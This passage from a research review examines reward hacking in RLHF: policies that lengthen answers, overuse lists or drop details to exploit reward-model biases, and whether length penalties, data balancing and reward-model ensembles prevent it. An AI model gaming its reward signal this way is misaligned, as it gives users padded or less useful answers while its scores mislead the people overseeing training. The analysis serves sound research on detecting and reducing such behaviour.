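If the reward model causes the growth, a developer might try to hold the policy back while leaving the reward model as it is. Singhal and colleagues tried four ways of doing this:

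- tripling the KL penalty;
- adding a term to the score that falls as the answer gets longer;
- leaving answers above a length limit out of the updates;
- rescaling the scores by their recent average and spread.

In every case, the answers were still longer than the starting policy's, and the score was lower than under standard PPO. The length penalty failed on WebGPT and Stack, where the reward did not rise during training. Omitting long answers failed on Stack and RLCD. On RLCD, answers were 97 tokens long with a tripled KL penalty, slightly longer than with the original penalty.

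Rescaling the reward scores worked best on WebGPT. It cut the average answer from 230 to 128 tokens and lowered its reward from 0.25 to −0.05, but the shorter answers still won 49% of simulated judges' comparisons with standard PPO. The roughly hundred extra tokens under standard PPO therefore raised the reward with almost no improvement in judged quality. If the judges were biased towards length, as critics of simulated judging often object, they would be expected to favour the longer answers, which makes this evidence stronger. It is probably the clearest sign of length bias in the study. Rescaling did worse on the other datasets, winning 46% of comparisons on Stack and 41% on RLCD.

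Later work has had similar trouble with penalties. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested a length penalty at a different point, when a reward model labels new preference data between rounds of training. The penalty often failed, and its best setting shortened the answers only a little and made them worse. A length-regularised version of DPO cut the average length by about 6%, from 1,709 to 1,613.

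A length penalty can also shorten answers but make them worse in other ways. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment that used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that draws several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four training runs for each. The penalised policies wrote shorter answers but expressed more confidence, and they answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. *Reward Bias Substitution* proposes that when a policy can no longer gain score through length, training reinforces another feature that the reward model overrates.

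### Changing the preference data

Singhal and colleagues also tried to remove the length preference from the data before training the reward model. Length balancing discards pairs until length no longer predicts which answer is preferred. If pairs whose preferred answer is 20 tokens longer outnumber pairs whose preferred answer is 20 tokens shorter, it drops enough of the first kind to make the numbers equal. It does the same for every other length difference, in steps of 10 tokens.

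Random-pair augmentation instead adds data by pairing an answer that lost its original comparison with a winning answer to a different question. The losing answer is now labeled as preferred because it addresses its own question and the other answer doesn't. Since winning answers tend to be longer, the off-topic answer is often the longer one, and a reward model that relies on length gets such pairs wrong. The added pairs amounted to 25% of the original data.

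| | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT correlation | Stack accuracy | Stack correlation | RLCD accuracy | RLCD correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70% | 0.55 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Length balancing | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Random pairs | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80% | 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on WebGPT, but also nearly all of the accuracy. Lost data can hardly explain the drop, because equalising a split of 55.7 to 44.3 removes only about 11% of the pairs if the preference for longer answers is similar across length differences. It seems more likely that the reward model had learned little from WebGPT apart from length. On Stack, balancing lowered accuracy by 8 points but left a usable reward model. PPO against that model gave the study's best combination of brevity and quality, with answers that were shorter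 than the starting policy's and beat standard PPO's in 57% of comparisons.

RLCD is puzzling because balancing left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.62. Singhal and colleagues suggest that their reward models were brittle and easily picked up spurious features. The way RLCD was made offers a more specific explanation. An instruction to be unhelpful changes many things at once. For example, the helpful answer may offer a suggestion and a reason for it, while the unhelpful one dismisses the user. Balancing makes the longer answer win half the time, but it leaves these other differences in the data, so the reward model can still learn from them. Among new answers to a prompt, those with more suggestions and reasons will usually be longer, so the scores still correlate with length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the same problem when a language model rewrites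 an answer to change its clarity, because the length may change too.

On this explanation, some of the remaining correlation is legitimate, and balancing would not remove it. Alternatively, because balancing equalises only the dataset as a whole, longer answers may still win on some kinds of prompt and lose on others, and a reward model could learn both rules. Scoring padded copies of the same answer would help decide between the two explanations, since padding adds length without adding suggestions or reasons.

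Random pairs gave better reward model measurements, lowering the length correlation on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. On Stack, the resulting policy won 58% against standard PPO, though its answers, at 256 tokens, were no shorter. On RLCD, the reward model with the lower length correlation produced longer answers than standard PPO, 112 tokens compared with 94, and the policy won only 44%. A correlation measured on the starting policy's answers evidently does not reliably predict what happens once training has changed the policy. *RRM* (2024) extended the random-pair method by shuffling the whole dataset twice, so that each original example yields up to 45 comparisons.

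### Results on newer models

The 2023 experiments used small models and open datasets, but answers also grew longer in the experiments reported in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026). This happened even though several newer reward models penalise padding in arithmetic answers, as Fein and colleagues found. Li, Lou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, without its reasoning mode, by GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat requests with an automatic judge, the average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and the judged score rose from 77.2 to 90.6.

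In the tests by Fein and colleagues, this reward model had only a weak length correlation among chat answers to the same prompt. A weak correlation can still matter under strong optimisation. If length and score follow a joint normal distribution, the ideal policy under a KL penalty shifts the average length by

shift = correlation × (spread of length) × (spread of score) / β

If the correlation is 0.1, length has a spread of 300 tokens, score has a spread of 1, and β = 0.05, the shift is 600 tokens. This calculation shows only that the two findings are compatible, because real training does not reach the ideal that the formula describes, and the formula assumes that the relation between length and score holds far outside the original answers.

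In 2023, little of the gain on WebGPT remained at equal length, but Li and colleagues still found gains when length stayed roughly constant. They trained a second policy with a score that shrinks as an answer gets longer than the others in its group. Its answers averaged 1,178 tokens, almost the same as before training, and it scored 92.8, so the doubling in length had not contributed to the first policy's score. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO lowered the AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9 while answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. GRPO with length control raised the score from 40.1 to 44.1, at 859 tokens. Newer reward models apparently give enough credit for other qualities that a policy can improve without writing more, but it will still write more unless its length is controlled.

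How much longer answers become depends heavily on the setup. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward model and found that output grew by only 11% for Qwen3-4B and 10% for GLM-4.7-Flash. Its counts include the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, so they are not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues. Giving extra weight to the shorter of the good answers during training kept 98% to 102% of the average quality gain with about 30% fewer tokens. The reward model had faults besides length bias. Training against it lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score on a test of instruction following from 53.0 to 40.1, even as its scores for chat and creative writing rose sharply.

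Not every increase in length comes from the reward model's bias toward long answers. When Nvidia trained the model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the responses grew quickly, but most of the growth was in the reasoning, while the reward model judged only the final answer. Nvidia's researchers conclude that the model was using more computation to get better scores, not reward hacking. The training algorithm can also contribute. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that some loss functions, including the one in GRPO, have a built-in length bias that is independent of the reward. The harmlessness control of Singhal and colleagues (2023) addresses this problem for PPO, but a study that reports only longer answers under GRPO does not show whether the reward model or the loss function caused them.

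*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) isolates another factor, whether the reward stays fixed while the policy changes. Its reward comes from a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell expert answers from the policy's own. In two matched runs with a Qwen model, the discriminator used the same features, including length. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens when the researchers froze the discriminator, but only from 553 to 648 when they kept refitting it to the policy's latest answers. A frozen discriminator keeps rewarding extra length well after the policy has passed the experts' typical length, but refitting can let it learn that the policy's answers are now too long.

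## Ensemble experiments with simulated human preferences

To test whether an ensemble prevents reward hacking, researchers have to track the true quality of a policy's answers throughout optimisation. Paying people to judge that many answers is too expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labellers. Much of the favourable evidence about ensembles comes from experiments that copy this design.

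### The gold reward model

The stand-in, which they call the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The experiment has four steps:

- The policy writes two answers to each prompt.
- The gold reward model scores both, and the answer with the higher score counts as preferred.
- Smaller reward models, known as proxies, learn from these labels.
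- The researchers optimise the policy against a proxy and use the gold reward model to score the resulting answers.

Gao and colleagues made 100,000 labelled pairs in this way and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold score is correct by definition, so any difference between a proxy's ranking and the gold ranking is the proxy's error.

Simple curves described the rise and fall of the gold score as optimisation continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, then

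best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at α² / (4β), when d = α / (2β). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell.

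The peak's position is very sensitive to β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 1,400. With β = 0.15, the peak moves to about n = 180,000. An experiment that stops at a few thousand answers may therefore show no fall in the gold score, even though the proxy has the same kind of error.

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate how the fall happens. Suppose the longer answer is the better one in every training pair. The proxy learns that longer is better, and optimisation then pushes the policy to lengths that the training pairs never covered, where extra words don't help. They mention that in other experiments they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

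### Five reward models instead of one

Coste and colleagues applied the design to ensembles in 2023, using openly available models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. AlpacaFarm's developers had trained the model on human preferences. Each ensemble combined five proxy reward models of the same size, either 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters.

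The training data covered 46,000 prompts, with two answers to each. Coste and colleagues left the gold reward model's labels unchanged in one set and flipped a random 25% of them in a second, because human labellers disagree with each other about that often. They compared single reward models with ensembles that combined their members' scores in one of three ways: the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance. They tested best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500.

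Under best-of-n, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models reached final gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. (The paper's abstract gives the second figure as 70%.) These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero, and moving the zero changes the percentage. The win rates are clearer. With noisy labels, the ensemble's answer got a higher gold score than a single reward model's answer in 57.8% of comparisons for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty.

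The three rules score nearly the same on this measure, although with noisy labels the mean's gold score had begun to fall by the end of the range of n, while the other two rules' scores had not. With clean labels no rule's score fell, but this is weak evidence that the rules protect against overoptimisation, because Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation difficult to observe within the range of n they could feasibly test.

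PPO was a harder test for the ensembles. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline in gold score but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped the decline without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that it missed a good part of the possible improvement. When Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, the ensembles' gold scores stayed high with the small penalty.

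The table shows win rates against single reward models of the same size, all trained on noisy labels.

| Size of each member | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Under best-of-n, plain averaging brought most of the benefit. Under PPO, the mean of five very small reward models did no better than one of them alone, but the variance penalty still helped. This is probably because best-of-n can only choose among answers the original policy would write, whereas PPO can train the policy to produce more of whatever one faulty member scores too highly. In line with this explanation, the variance of the members' scores under noisy labels grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised the mean, but only about 20% when it optimised the mean with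 a variance penalty.

Ensembles of four did clearly better than ensembles of three, and ensembles of five did about as well as those of four. This doesn't show how much error the members share, because each additional member improves the ensemble less even when all errors are independent.

The single reward models had similar losses on held-out pairs, but some led to overoptimisation and others didn't. In one case, the model with the worst loss was the one that didn't. A developer who trains only one reward model therefore can't tell from its validation loss whether it will lead to overoptimisation. An ensemble of five is useful in practice partly because it makes the outcome depend less on luck.

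### What happened to length

Coste and colleagues print sample answers from the trained policies, which give some idea of how the ensembles affected verbosity. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO against a single reward model wrote about 220 words, mostly restating that Seattle-Tacoma is a major hub. This was close to the experiment's limit of 256 tokens. Coste and colleagues conclude that the reward model had apparently learned to favour long answers regardless of content. The gold reward model scored such answers poorly, so the design can detect a length preference stronger than the gold model's own.

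The ensembles' answers to the same prompt were shorter, at about 55 words for the mean and 110 to 115 for the other two rules. They were still padded with airlines, car rental firms and terminals, although the question needs only a name. They also place the airport 35, 43 or 70 miles away, though Seattle-Tacoma is less than 20 miles from the city centre. Asked for an analogy for cloud computing, the policy trained with the variance penalty wrote four times that the user can access data quickly and easily. Coste and colleagues call the ensembles' answers strong, which seems generous. In these two examples, which are too few to establish a pattern, the ensembles removed the worst repetition but left milder padding.

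### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models need about five times the memory and compute of one. Researchers have since tried to get the same benefit with less of both.

One approach shares most of the parameters between members. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrix W and adds to it the product BA of two narrow matrices, which are the only parts trained. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained five such adapters on one frozen language model. The adapters were too similar for their disagreement to be a good warning signal, so the researchers added a training term that pushes the members' A matrices apart. They tested the method on summaries of forum posts, with labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model. Optimising the mean of the five scores still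 led to overoptimisation, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement eliminated it.

That experiment used simulated labels, as in Gao and colleagues' design. Zhai and colleagues also ran a second experiment, on question answering, with human labels from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The penalty again improved the score from the evaluating reward model, but that model's training data included the same Anthropic collection.

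Another approach averages the reward models themselves. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned up to ten reward models from the same pretrained model, with different learning rates and data orders, and then averaged their weights parameter by parameter. The result is one reward model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. Averaging works only because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay similar enough for their averaged weights to form a working model. The preference labels can come from people or from an AI model. In a summarisation task, a policy trained against the averaged model beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to what the researchers call a preference oracle metric. The reward they used as a control still collapsed eventually, but later when they averaged more models.

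Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging scores does nothing against wrong labels, because each member memorises them, while averaging weights keeps mainly what all the training runs have in common. This seems to conflict with Coste and colleagues' results, in which combining scores helped more with flipped labels than with clean ones. The two claims may concern different data, since members that have all memorised the same wrong label will agree about that training pair but can still disagree about the new answers that a policy writes.

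*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) creates the variety of an ensemble inside a single model. It copies the feed-forward layers of a language model into eight "experts", one that is always active and seven that a router switches on selectively. After training on preference data, the experts are merged into one ordinary reward model by a weighted average. The merged model scored answers as quickly as a single reward model, while an ensemble of four took four times as long. A small GPT-4.1 model compared the answers of a policy trained against the merged model with those of a policy trained against the ensemble's mean. The merged model's policy won 22.0% of comparisons, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. A variant with fewer active experts lost more often than it won.

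Fu and Xue trained on human labels rather than simulated preferences, although they also call their evaluator a gold reward model. Their models were small even for 2026, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Some of the single reward models used for comparison were also very weak. One picked the preferred answer in only 44.6% of helpfulness pairs, which is worse than guessing.

These methods all save computing by making the ensemble members share a frozen base model, a pretrained starting point or copies of the same layers. The members therefore probably also share more of their errors. Fu and Xue warn that score averaging and weight averaging can both fail when the reward models have similar biases.

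### Errors that the gold model shares

Limited training data leaves the scores of unusual answers poorly determined, so ensemble members trained with different random seeds score those answers differently. Coste and colleagues' simulated experiments show that combining members reduces the harm from errors that differ between members, for several reward model sizes and amounts of data. Only a simulated design makes it affordable to score millions of answers and follow the true reward past its peak.

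What the design leaves out becomes clear when a member's error is written as a sum:

member's score − human judgement = (member's score − gold score) + (gold score − human judgement)

The experiment measures only the first part. Suppose people see no value in 100 words of padding, but the gold reward model adds 0.5 points for them and all five members have learned to do the same. The measured error is then zero. The members also agree, so the variance penalty is zero and the minimum equals the mean. The policy learns to pad its answers, and the gold score rises. If the members add 0.8 points instead, the measured error is 0.3, although the true error is 0.8. A reward model that correctly ignored the padding would have a measured error of 0.5.

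The gold model quite likely prefers longer answers, because AlpacaFarm's developers trained it on human choices, which often favour them. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work. They add that the results might not hold in real settings if the errors of different reward models are strongly correlated.

Adding label noise does not fill this gap, because random mistakes differ from a consistent bias. Suppose two groups of labellers are both wrong in 25% of the pairs where one answer is better, and the longer answer is the better one in half of those pairs. The first group makes its mistakes at random. The second picks the longer answer without reading in half of all pairs and judges the rest correctly.

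| | Random mistakes | Longer answer picked unread in half of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the better answer is longer | 75% | 100% |
| Correct when the better answer is shorter | 75% | 50% |
| Longer answer chosen when both are equally good | 50% | 75% |

Random mistakes weaken the signal but don't favour either length. Among 10,000 equally good pairs, chance would typically move the longer answer's share of choices only half a percentage point from 50%. With the second group, a reward model that fits the equally good pairs gives the longer answer an advantage of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1 points. Every ensemble member trained on those labels will tend to learn that advantage, and more data will make their estimates of it more precise. Ramé and colleagues list length among the simple criteria that tired labellers fall back on, and treat this as a form of label noise. But all training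 runs share a length preference that helps to predict the labels, so by their own argument averaging the weights would keep it.

Replacing the simulated labels with human ones removes the blind spot only if the evaluator is also independent. Fu and Xue trained their gold reward model on the same human comparisons as the reward models it evaluated, so it may have learned the same preference for length. Eisenstein and colleagues recognised this risk in their own evaluator and added a second judge that was not trained on the preference data. Using human labels, they found ensembles less effective than Coste and colleagues had.

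## Ensemble experiments with real human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues published their experiments in 2023 and revised the paper in 2024. An earlier negative result had suggested that the ensemble members' pretraining might matter.

### Disagreement among copies of one model

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried to reduce the number of comparisons that people have to label by using active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples to label next. One of their rules picked the pairs of summaries on which the members of an ensemble disagreed most. Every member started from the same pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. The members differed only in the random starting values of the scoring layer and in which half of the comparisons they were trained on. After 4,096 comparisons, the ensemble trained on pairs picked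 by this rule was no more accurate than one trained on randomly selected pairs.

Either the selection rule or the disagreement itself could have been at fault. To find out which, Gleave and Irving used labels from a reward model trained on all the human data, which gave them the correct probability for every pair. They checked whether the members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for at most 13% of the variation in error. This also matters for reward hacking, because the mean minus the standard deviation relies on disagreement among the members too.

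Gleave and Irving thought that an ensemble with thousands of members might be good enough. That seems optimistic, because a larger ensemble measures disagreement more precisely but still misses the mistakes its members share. Gleave and Irving suspected that their members were too similar because all came from one pretrained model. They proposed pretraining several models but did not test this.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

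Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The models were versions of T5, an older family of language models from Google. Each model's random seed set its initial parameters and its sample of web text. The samples differed because no model completed a full pass through the text collection.

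They then gave each of the five pretrained models five separate rounds of reward training with different seeds. This produced 25 reward models for every task and size. Each pretrain ensemble combines five of them, and so does each finetune ensemble, whose members share one pretraining. There were three tasks:

- **TL;DR**: summarising posts from the website Reddit. The reward models learned from people's choices between two summaries.
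- **Helpfulness**: continuing a conversation as an assistant. The reward models learned from half of a 44,000-example set of Anthropic's human comparisons, and the other half went to the policy.
- **XSum/NLI**: summarising news articles without contradicting them. Here the reward model learned from labels on whether one text follows from another, so it is a test of factual consistency and involves no preferences.

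Eisenstein and colleagues used a T5-large model as the policy for summaries and a small version of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, for conversations. They ran best-of-n with up to 64 summaries or 32 conversation replies. For reinforcement learning, they trained a separate policy for each of several KL penalty strengths, using a fixed number of steps that brought each policy roughly to convergence.

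People labeled the preference data but did not evaluate the results. The main evaluator was a reward model built on the larger T5-XXL and trained on the same data as the models under test. It agreed with 79.5% of human labels on TL;DR, compared with an average of 71.4% for the XL models. On Helpfulness, it agreed with 71.5%, only slightly more than the XL models' 69.2%.

### Similar accuracy, different favourites

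On held-out comparisons, the 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate. On TL;DR and Helpfulness, the standard deviation of accuracy was below one percentage point at every size. But equally accurate models can still disagree. Two models that are each wrong on 28.6% of pairs may be wrong on the same pairs or on entirely different ones, in which case they disagree on 57% of all pairs.

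Eisenstein and colleagues describe the problem as underspecification: the training data and the accuracy test do not determine how a model behaves on other inputs. Suppose that good summaries in the data usually name the poster's problem and end with the poster's question. One reward model may learn to reward naming the problem and another to reward ending with the question, and they will rank nearly all the test pairs alike. A policy trained against the second model can learn to end any output with a question, and the two models will then disagree about its outputs. Pretraining determines which features a model represents when reward training starts, so models with the same pretraining probably tend to learn to reward the same ones.

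To measure the effect, the researchers let one reward model choose the best of n answers and let the others score its choice. The table gives the rise in the chooser's own average score over a single random answer, and the share of that rise that appears in the other models' scores. (The shares are calculated from the averages in the paper's appendix.)

| Task and size | Rise in the chooser's own score | Share confirmed, same pretraining | Share confirmed, different pretraining |
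|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | 1.4 | 94% | 80% |
| TL;DR, large | 2.1 | 92% | 74% |
| TL;DR, XL | 2.2 | 89% | 76% |
| Helpfulness, base | 1.6 | 92% | 78% |
| Helpfulness, large | 1.6 | 90% | 79% |
| Helpfulness, XL | 1.7 | 89% | 81% |

For XL models on TL;DR, 11% of the rise in score appears only in the scores of the model that chose the outputs. Another 13% also appears in the scores of models with the same pretraining, but not in those of models with different pretraining. A finetune ensemble can average away much of the 11% but not the 13%, because all its members share it. The remaining 76% appears across models with different pretraining. It includes both the real improvement in quality and any error that all the models make, and comparing these models cannot separate the two.

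The gap between same and different pretraining persists in larger models, as the paper stresses, but on Helpfulness it shrank with each increase in model size, from 14 points to 11 to 8. On TL;DR there was no steady trend. Three sizes are too few to predict the gap for reward models of 30 or 70 billion parameters.

The confirmed shares hardly depend on n. For XL models on TL;DR, they were already 90% and 76% at n = 2. In this range, best-of-n selection therefore raised the shared and unshared parts of the score by about the same proportion, as in the mild case that Gao and colleagues worked out for normally distributed errors. Much of the disagreement was also present before any optimisation. Given two ordinary summaries, XL models with different pretrainings chose different ones 22% of the time, compared with 14% for models with the same pretraining. With 16 summaries, the figures were 60%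 and 43%.

Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement between reward models. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues drew five summaries of each post from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for pairs with different pretraining.

These results cast doubt on the common check of training a policy with one reward model and measuring the outcome with another. Anthropic's researchers used this check in 2022 with two reward models trained on separate halves of their preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that it may have understated reward hacking because both models had the same pretraining data.

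### What the ensembles gained

Under best-of-n, both kinds of ensemble beat single reward models, and pretrain ensembles did best. The table shows how often T5-XXL scored the chosen answer above one from the starting policy, with n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for Helpfulness. Both ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

| | TL;DR, base | TL;DR, large | TL;DR, XL | Helpfulness, base | Helpfulness, large | Helpfulness, XL |
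|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 75.9% | 77.9% |
| Finetune ensemble | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% | 74.1% | 77.6% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 75.2% | 79.2% | 81.6% |

On TL;DR at the largest size, the pretrain ensemble cut the share of lost comparisons by about a third, from 14.7% to 10.0%. The finetune ensemble achieved less than half of that reduction. On Helpfulness, the finetune ensemble achieved about two thirds of the pretrain ensemble's reduction. This is consistent with the previous table, where the reward-training seed accounted for more of the unconfirmed rise than the pretraining did.

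Model size mattered at least as much as the number of ensemble members. On TL;DR, one XL model did as well as a pretrain ensemble of five large models, even though the ensemble has more parameters in total (3.85 billion against 3 billion) and needs five pretraining runs. On Helpfulness, the ensemble was ahead by 1.3 points. These figures suggest that a developer able to train either would have little reason to prefer the ensemble for summaries.

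How the scores were combined made little difference. The mean was usually the best method or close to it. The minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation did slightly better only for the smallest models on TL;DR, where Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members' scores vary more.

The differences were larger with reinforcement learning. The next table shows T5-XXL's average score for Helpfulness policies trained against base-size reward models. The KL penalty weakens with each row.

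| KL coefficient | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The strongest penalty tested, 0.3, kept the single reward model's policy close to its starting point, and the policy scored 0.64. With the weakest penalty, its score ended up far lower. The pretrain ensemble withstood more optimisation than the others, but its score eventually fell too. Coste and colleagues had found that a small KL penalty kept their ensembles from declining under simulated labels.

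Larger reward models were more robust to a weaker penalty. On TL;DR with large models, reducing the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score for single models and for the mean of the finetune ensemble, but raised it from 1.85 to 2.04 for the mean of the pretrain ensemble. With XL models, no ensemble's score fell, although the single model's score still fell on Helpfulness.

Eisenstein and colleagues report that pretrain ensembles consistently gave a better trade-off between score and distance from the starting policy. Their plots show this for the median. For the mean, the advantage is less clear in places. On TL;DR at XL size with the weakest penalty, the two kinds of ensemble finished almost level, at 2.37 for pretrain and 2.36 for finetune, well above the single model's 1.73. (Policies with the same coefficient can end up at different distances, so this comparison does not refute the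 claim about the trade-off.)

On XSum/NLI, ensembles of either kind brought only small gains. Eisenstein and colleagues conjecture that all the models reward the same simple strategy of writing very little.

### A second evaluator

T5-XXL was trained on the same labels as the reward models, so it may have learned the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also asked PaLM-2-Large, a general language model that had not been trained on the preference data, which of two answers was better. They presented each pair in both orders, collected eight judgments per order and used the majority. Because this was expensive, they evaluated only the XL reward models this way.

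PaLM 2 partly confirmed the ranking. Under best-of-n, ensembles were significantly better than single reward models on both tasks. The difference between pretrain and finetune ensembles was significant only on TL;DR, where pretrain ensembles were better. In reinforcement learning, pretrain ensembles achieved equal or better win rates while staying closer to the starting policy, most clearly on Helpfulness.

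But the PaLM 2 evaluation also revealed reward hacking that T5-XXL had missed. The win rates it measured fell as the policies moved further from their starting point, while T5-XXL's scores for the XL ensembles kept rising. This would be expected if T5-XXL shared errors with the models it was judging. The favourable figures for reinforcement learning, and possibly those for best-of-n, therefore look somewhat inflated. PaLM 2 is not a neutral judge either, since language models used as judges often favour long answers.

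### Failures that the ensembles did not prevent

Average win rates can hide a change that affects nearly every answer, so Eisenstein and colleagues read the trained policies' outputs, picked out five conspicuous changes and measured each one during training. They used large reward models and compared policies trained against the mean of a pretrain ensemble with policies trained against its individual members.

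On TL;DR, summaries grew substantially longer when the policy was trained against each individual reward model, and doubled in length under the ensemble. In the human data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and both were much shorter than the trained policy's summaries. Summaries could not grow past the 128-token cap used in training.

The policy also copied more from the original post. The longest overlap between a summary and the post doubled too, although people had shown only a slight preference for copying. This may be a side effect of longer summaries rather than a separate failure. The paper's text describes the measure as the longest common subsequence, which can skip words and so grows almost automatically with the length of the summary. The plot's caption calls it the longest common substring, an unbroken run of text, which would be better evidence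 of copying.

On Helpfulness, the policy learned to write lists much more often. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After training, the share was about 50% for the policy trained against the ensemble mean and for those trained against three of its five members. Policies trained against the other two members wrote fewer lists, so the ensemble mean reproduced an error that most but not all of its members shared.

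The paper also includes a wordy Helpfulness answer that does not respond to the request. All the reward models shown scored it above average, so no rule for combining their scores could have marked it as bad.

It is unclear how much worse the longer summaries were. For the pretrain ensemble of large models, T5-XXL gave its highest score to the setting in which summaries doubled in length. PaLM 2 judged only policies trained with XL models. A summary twice as long may cover more of the post, and nobody compared old and new summaries of equal length, as Singhal and colleagues did for their policies. The evidence does show that all the ensemble members pushed length far beyond anything in the human data, even though their pretraining seeds differed.

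XSum/NLI produced the opposite error. Optimizing against any single ensemble member, or against the ensemble, made the summaries shorter and less specific, and the share of numbers in them dropped quickly. Suppose an article reports that four brothers, aged 37 to 50, face charges over a charity between 2008 and 2014. A summary that includes the ages and dates can get them wrong, so "Four brothers appeared in court" is safer. A reward for factual consistency therefore favours leaving details out, whereas the reward based on people's choices between summaries favoured putting more in. The error that ensemble members share depends on the training signal and is not always a bias towards length.

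### Extrapolation, or a preference in the labels

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to how reward models extrapolate. Earlier research had found that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples in the training data, but underestimate it far from that boundary. Optimisation moves the policy's answers far from the boundary, where the ensemble members may all extrapolate the same trend.

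A simple calculation shows how a shared length bias defeats a penalty for disagreement. Suppose the training summaries have 20 to 40 words, with an average of 30, and people prefer the longer ones slightly more often. Five ensemble members have learned to add 0.018, 0.019, 0.020, 0.021 and 0.022 points for every extra word. An 80-word summary then gets a bonus of 0.90 to 1.10 points, with a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.07. If people like no summary longer than 45 words, every member is badly wrong, but the mean minus the standard deviation is still 0.93. The standard deviation grows in proportion to the bonus, so the penalty removes the same small fraction of the bonus however long the summary is. Developers would have to subtract more than 14 standard deviations to cancel the bonus, which would also heavily penalize many good answers on which the members happen to disagree.

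The experiments support part of this account by showing that the policies' answers left the range of the human data, and that training against different members changed the answers in the same direction. But the explanation is about how the spread of the members' scores changes with distance from the training data, and the experiments do not measure this. The claim that other methods of estimating uncertainty would fail in the same way is also a conjecture, as is the hope that methods that explicitly track distance from the training data would do better.

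The growing disagreement during reinforcement learning is compatible with the explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much the ensemble members disagreed about five summaries from the same policy. Once all five are long, length hardly distinguishes them, and their ranking depends on features the members judge differently. Every member could still score all five above a short summary.

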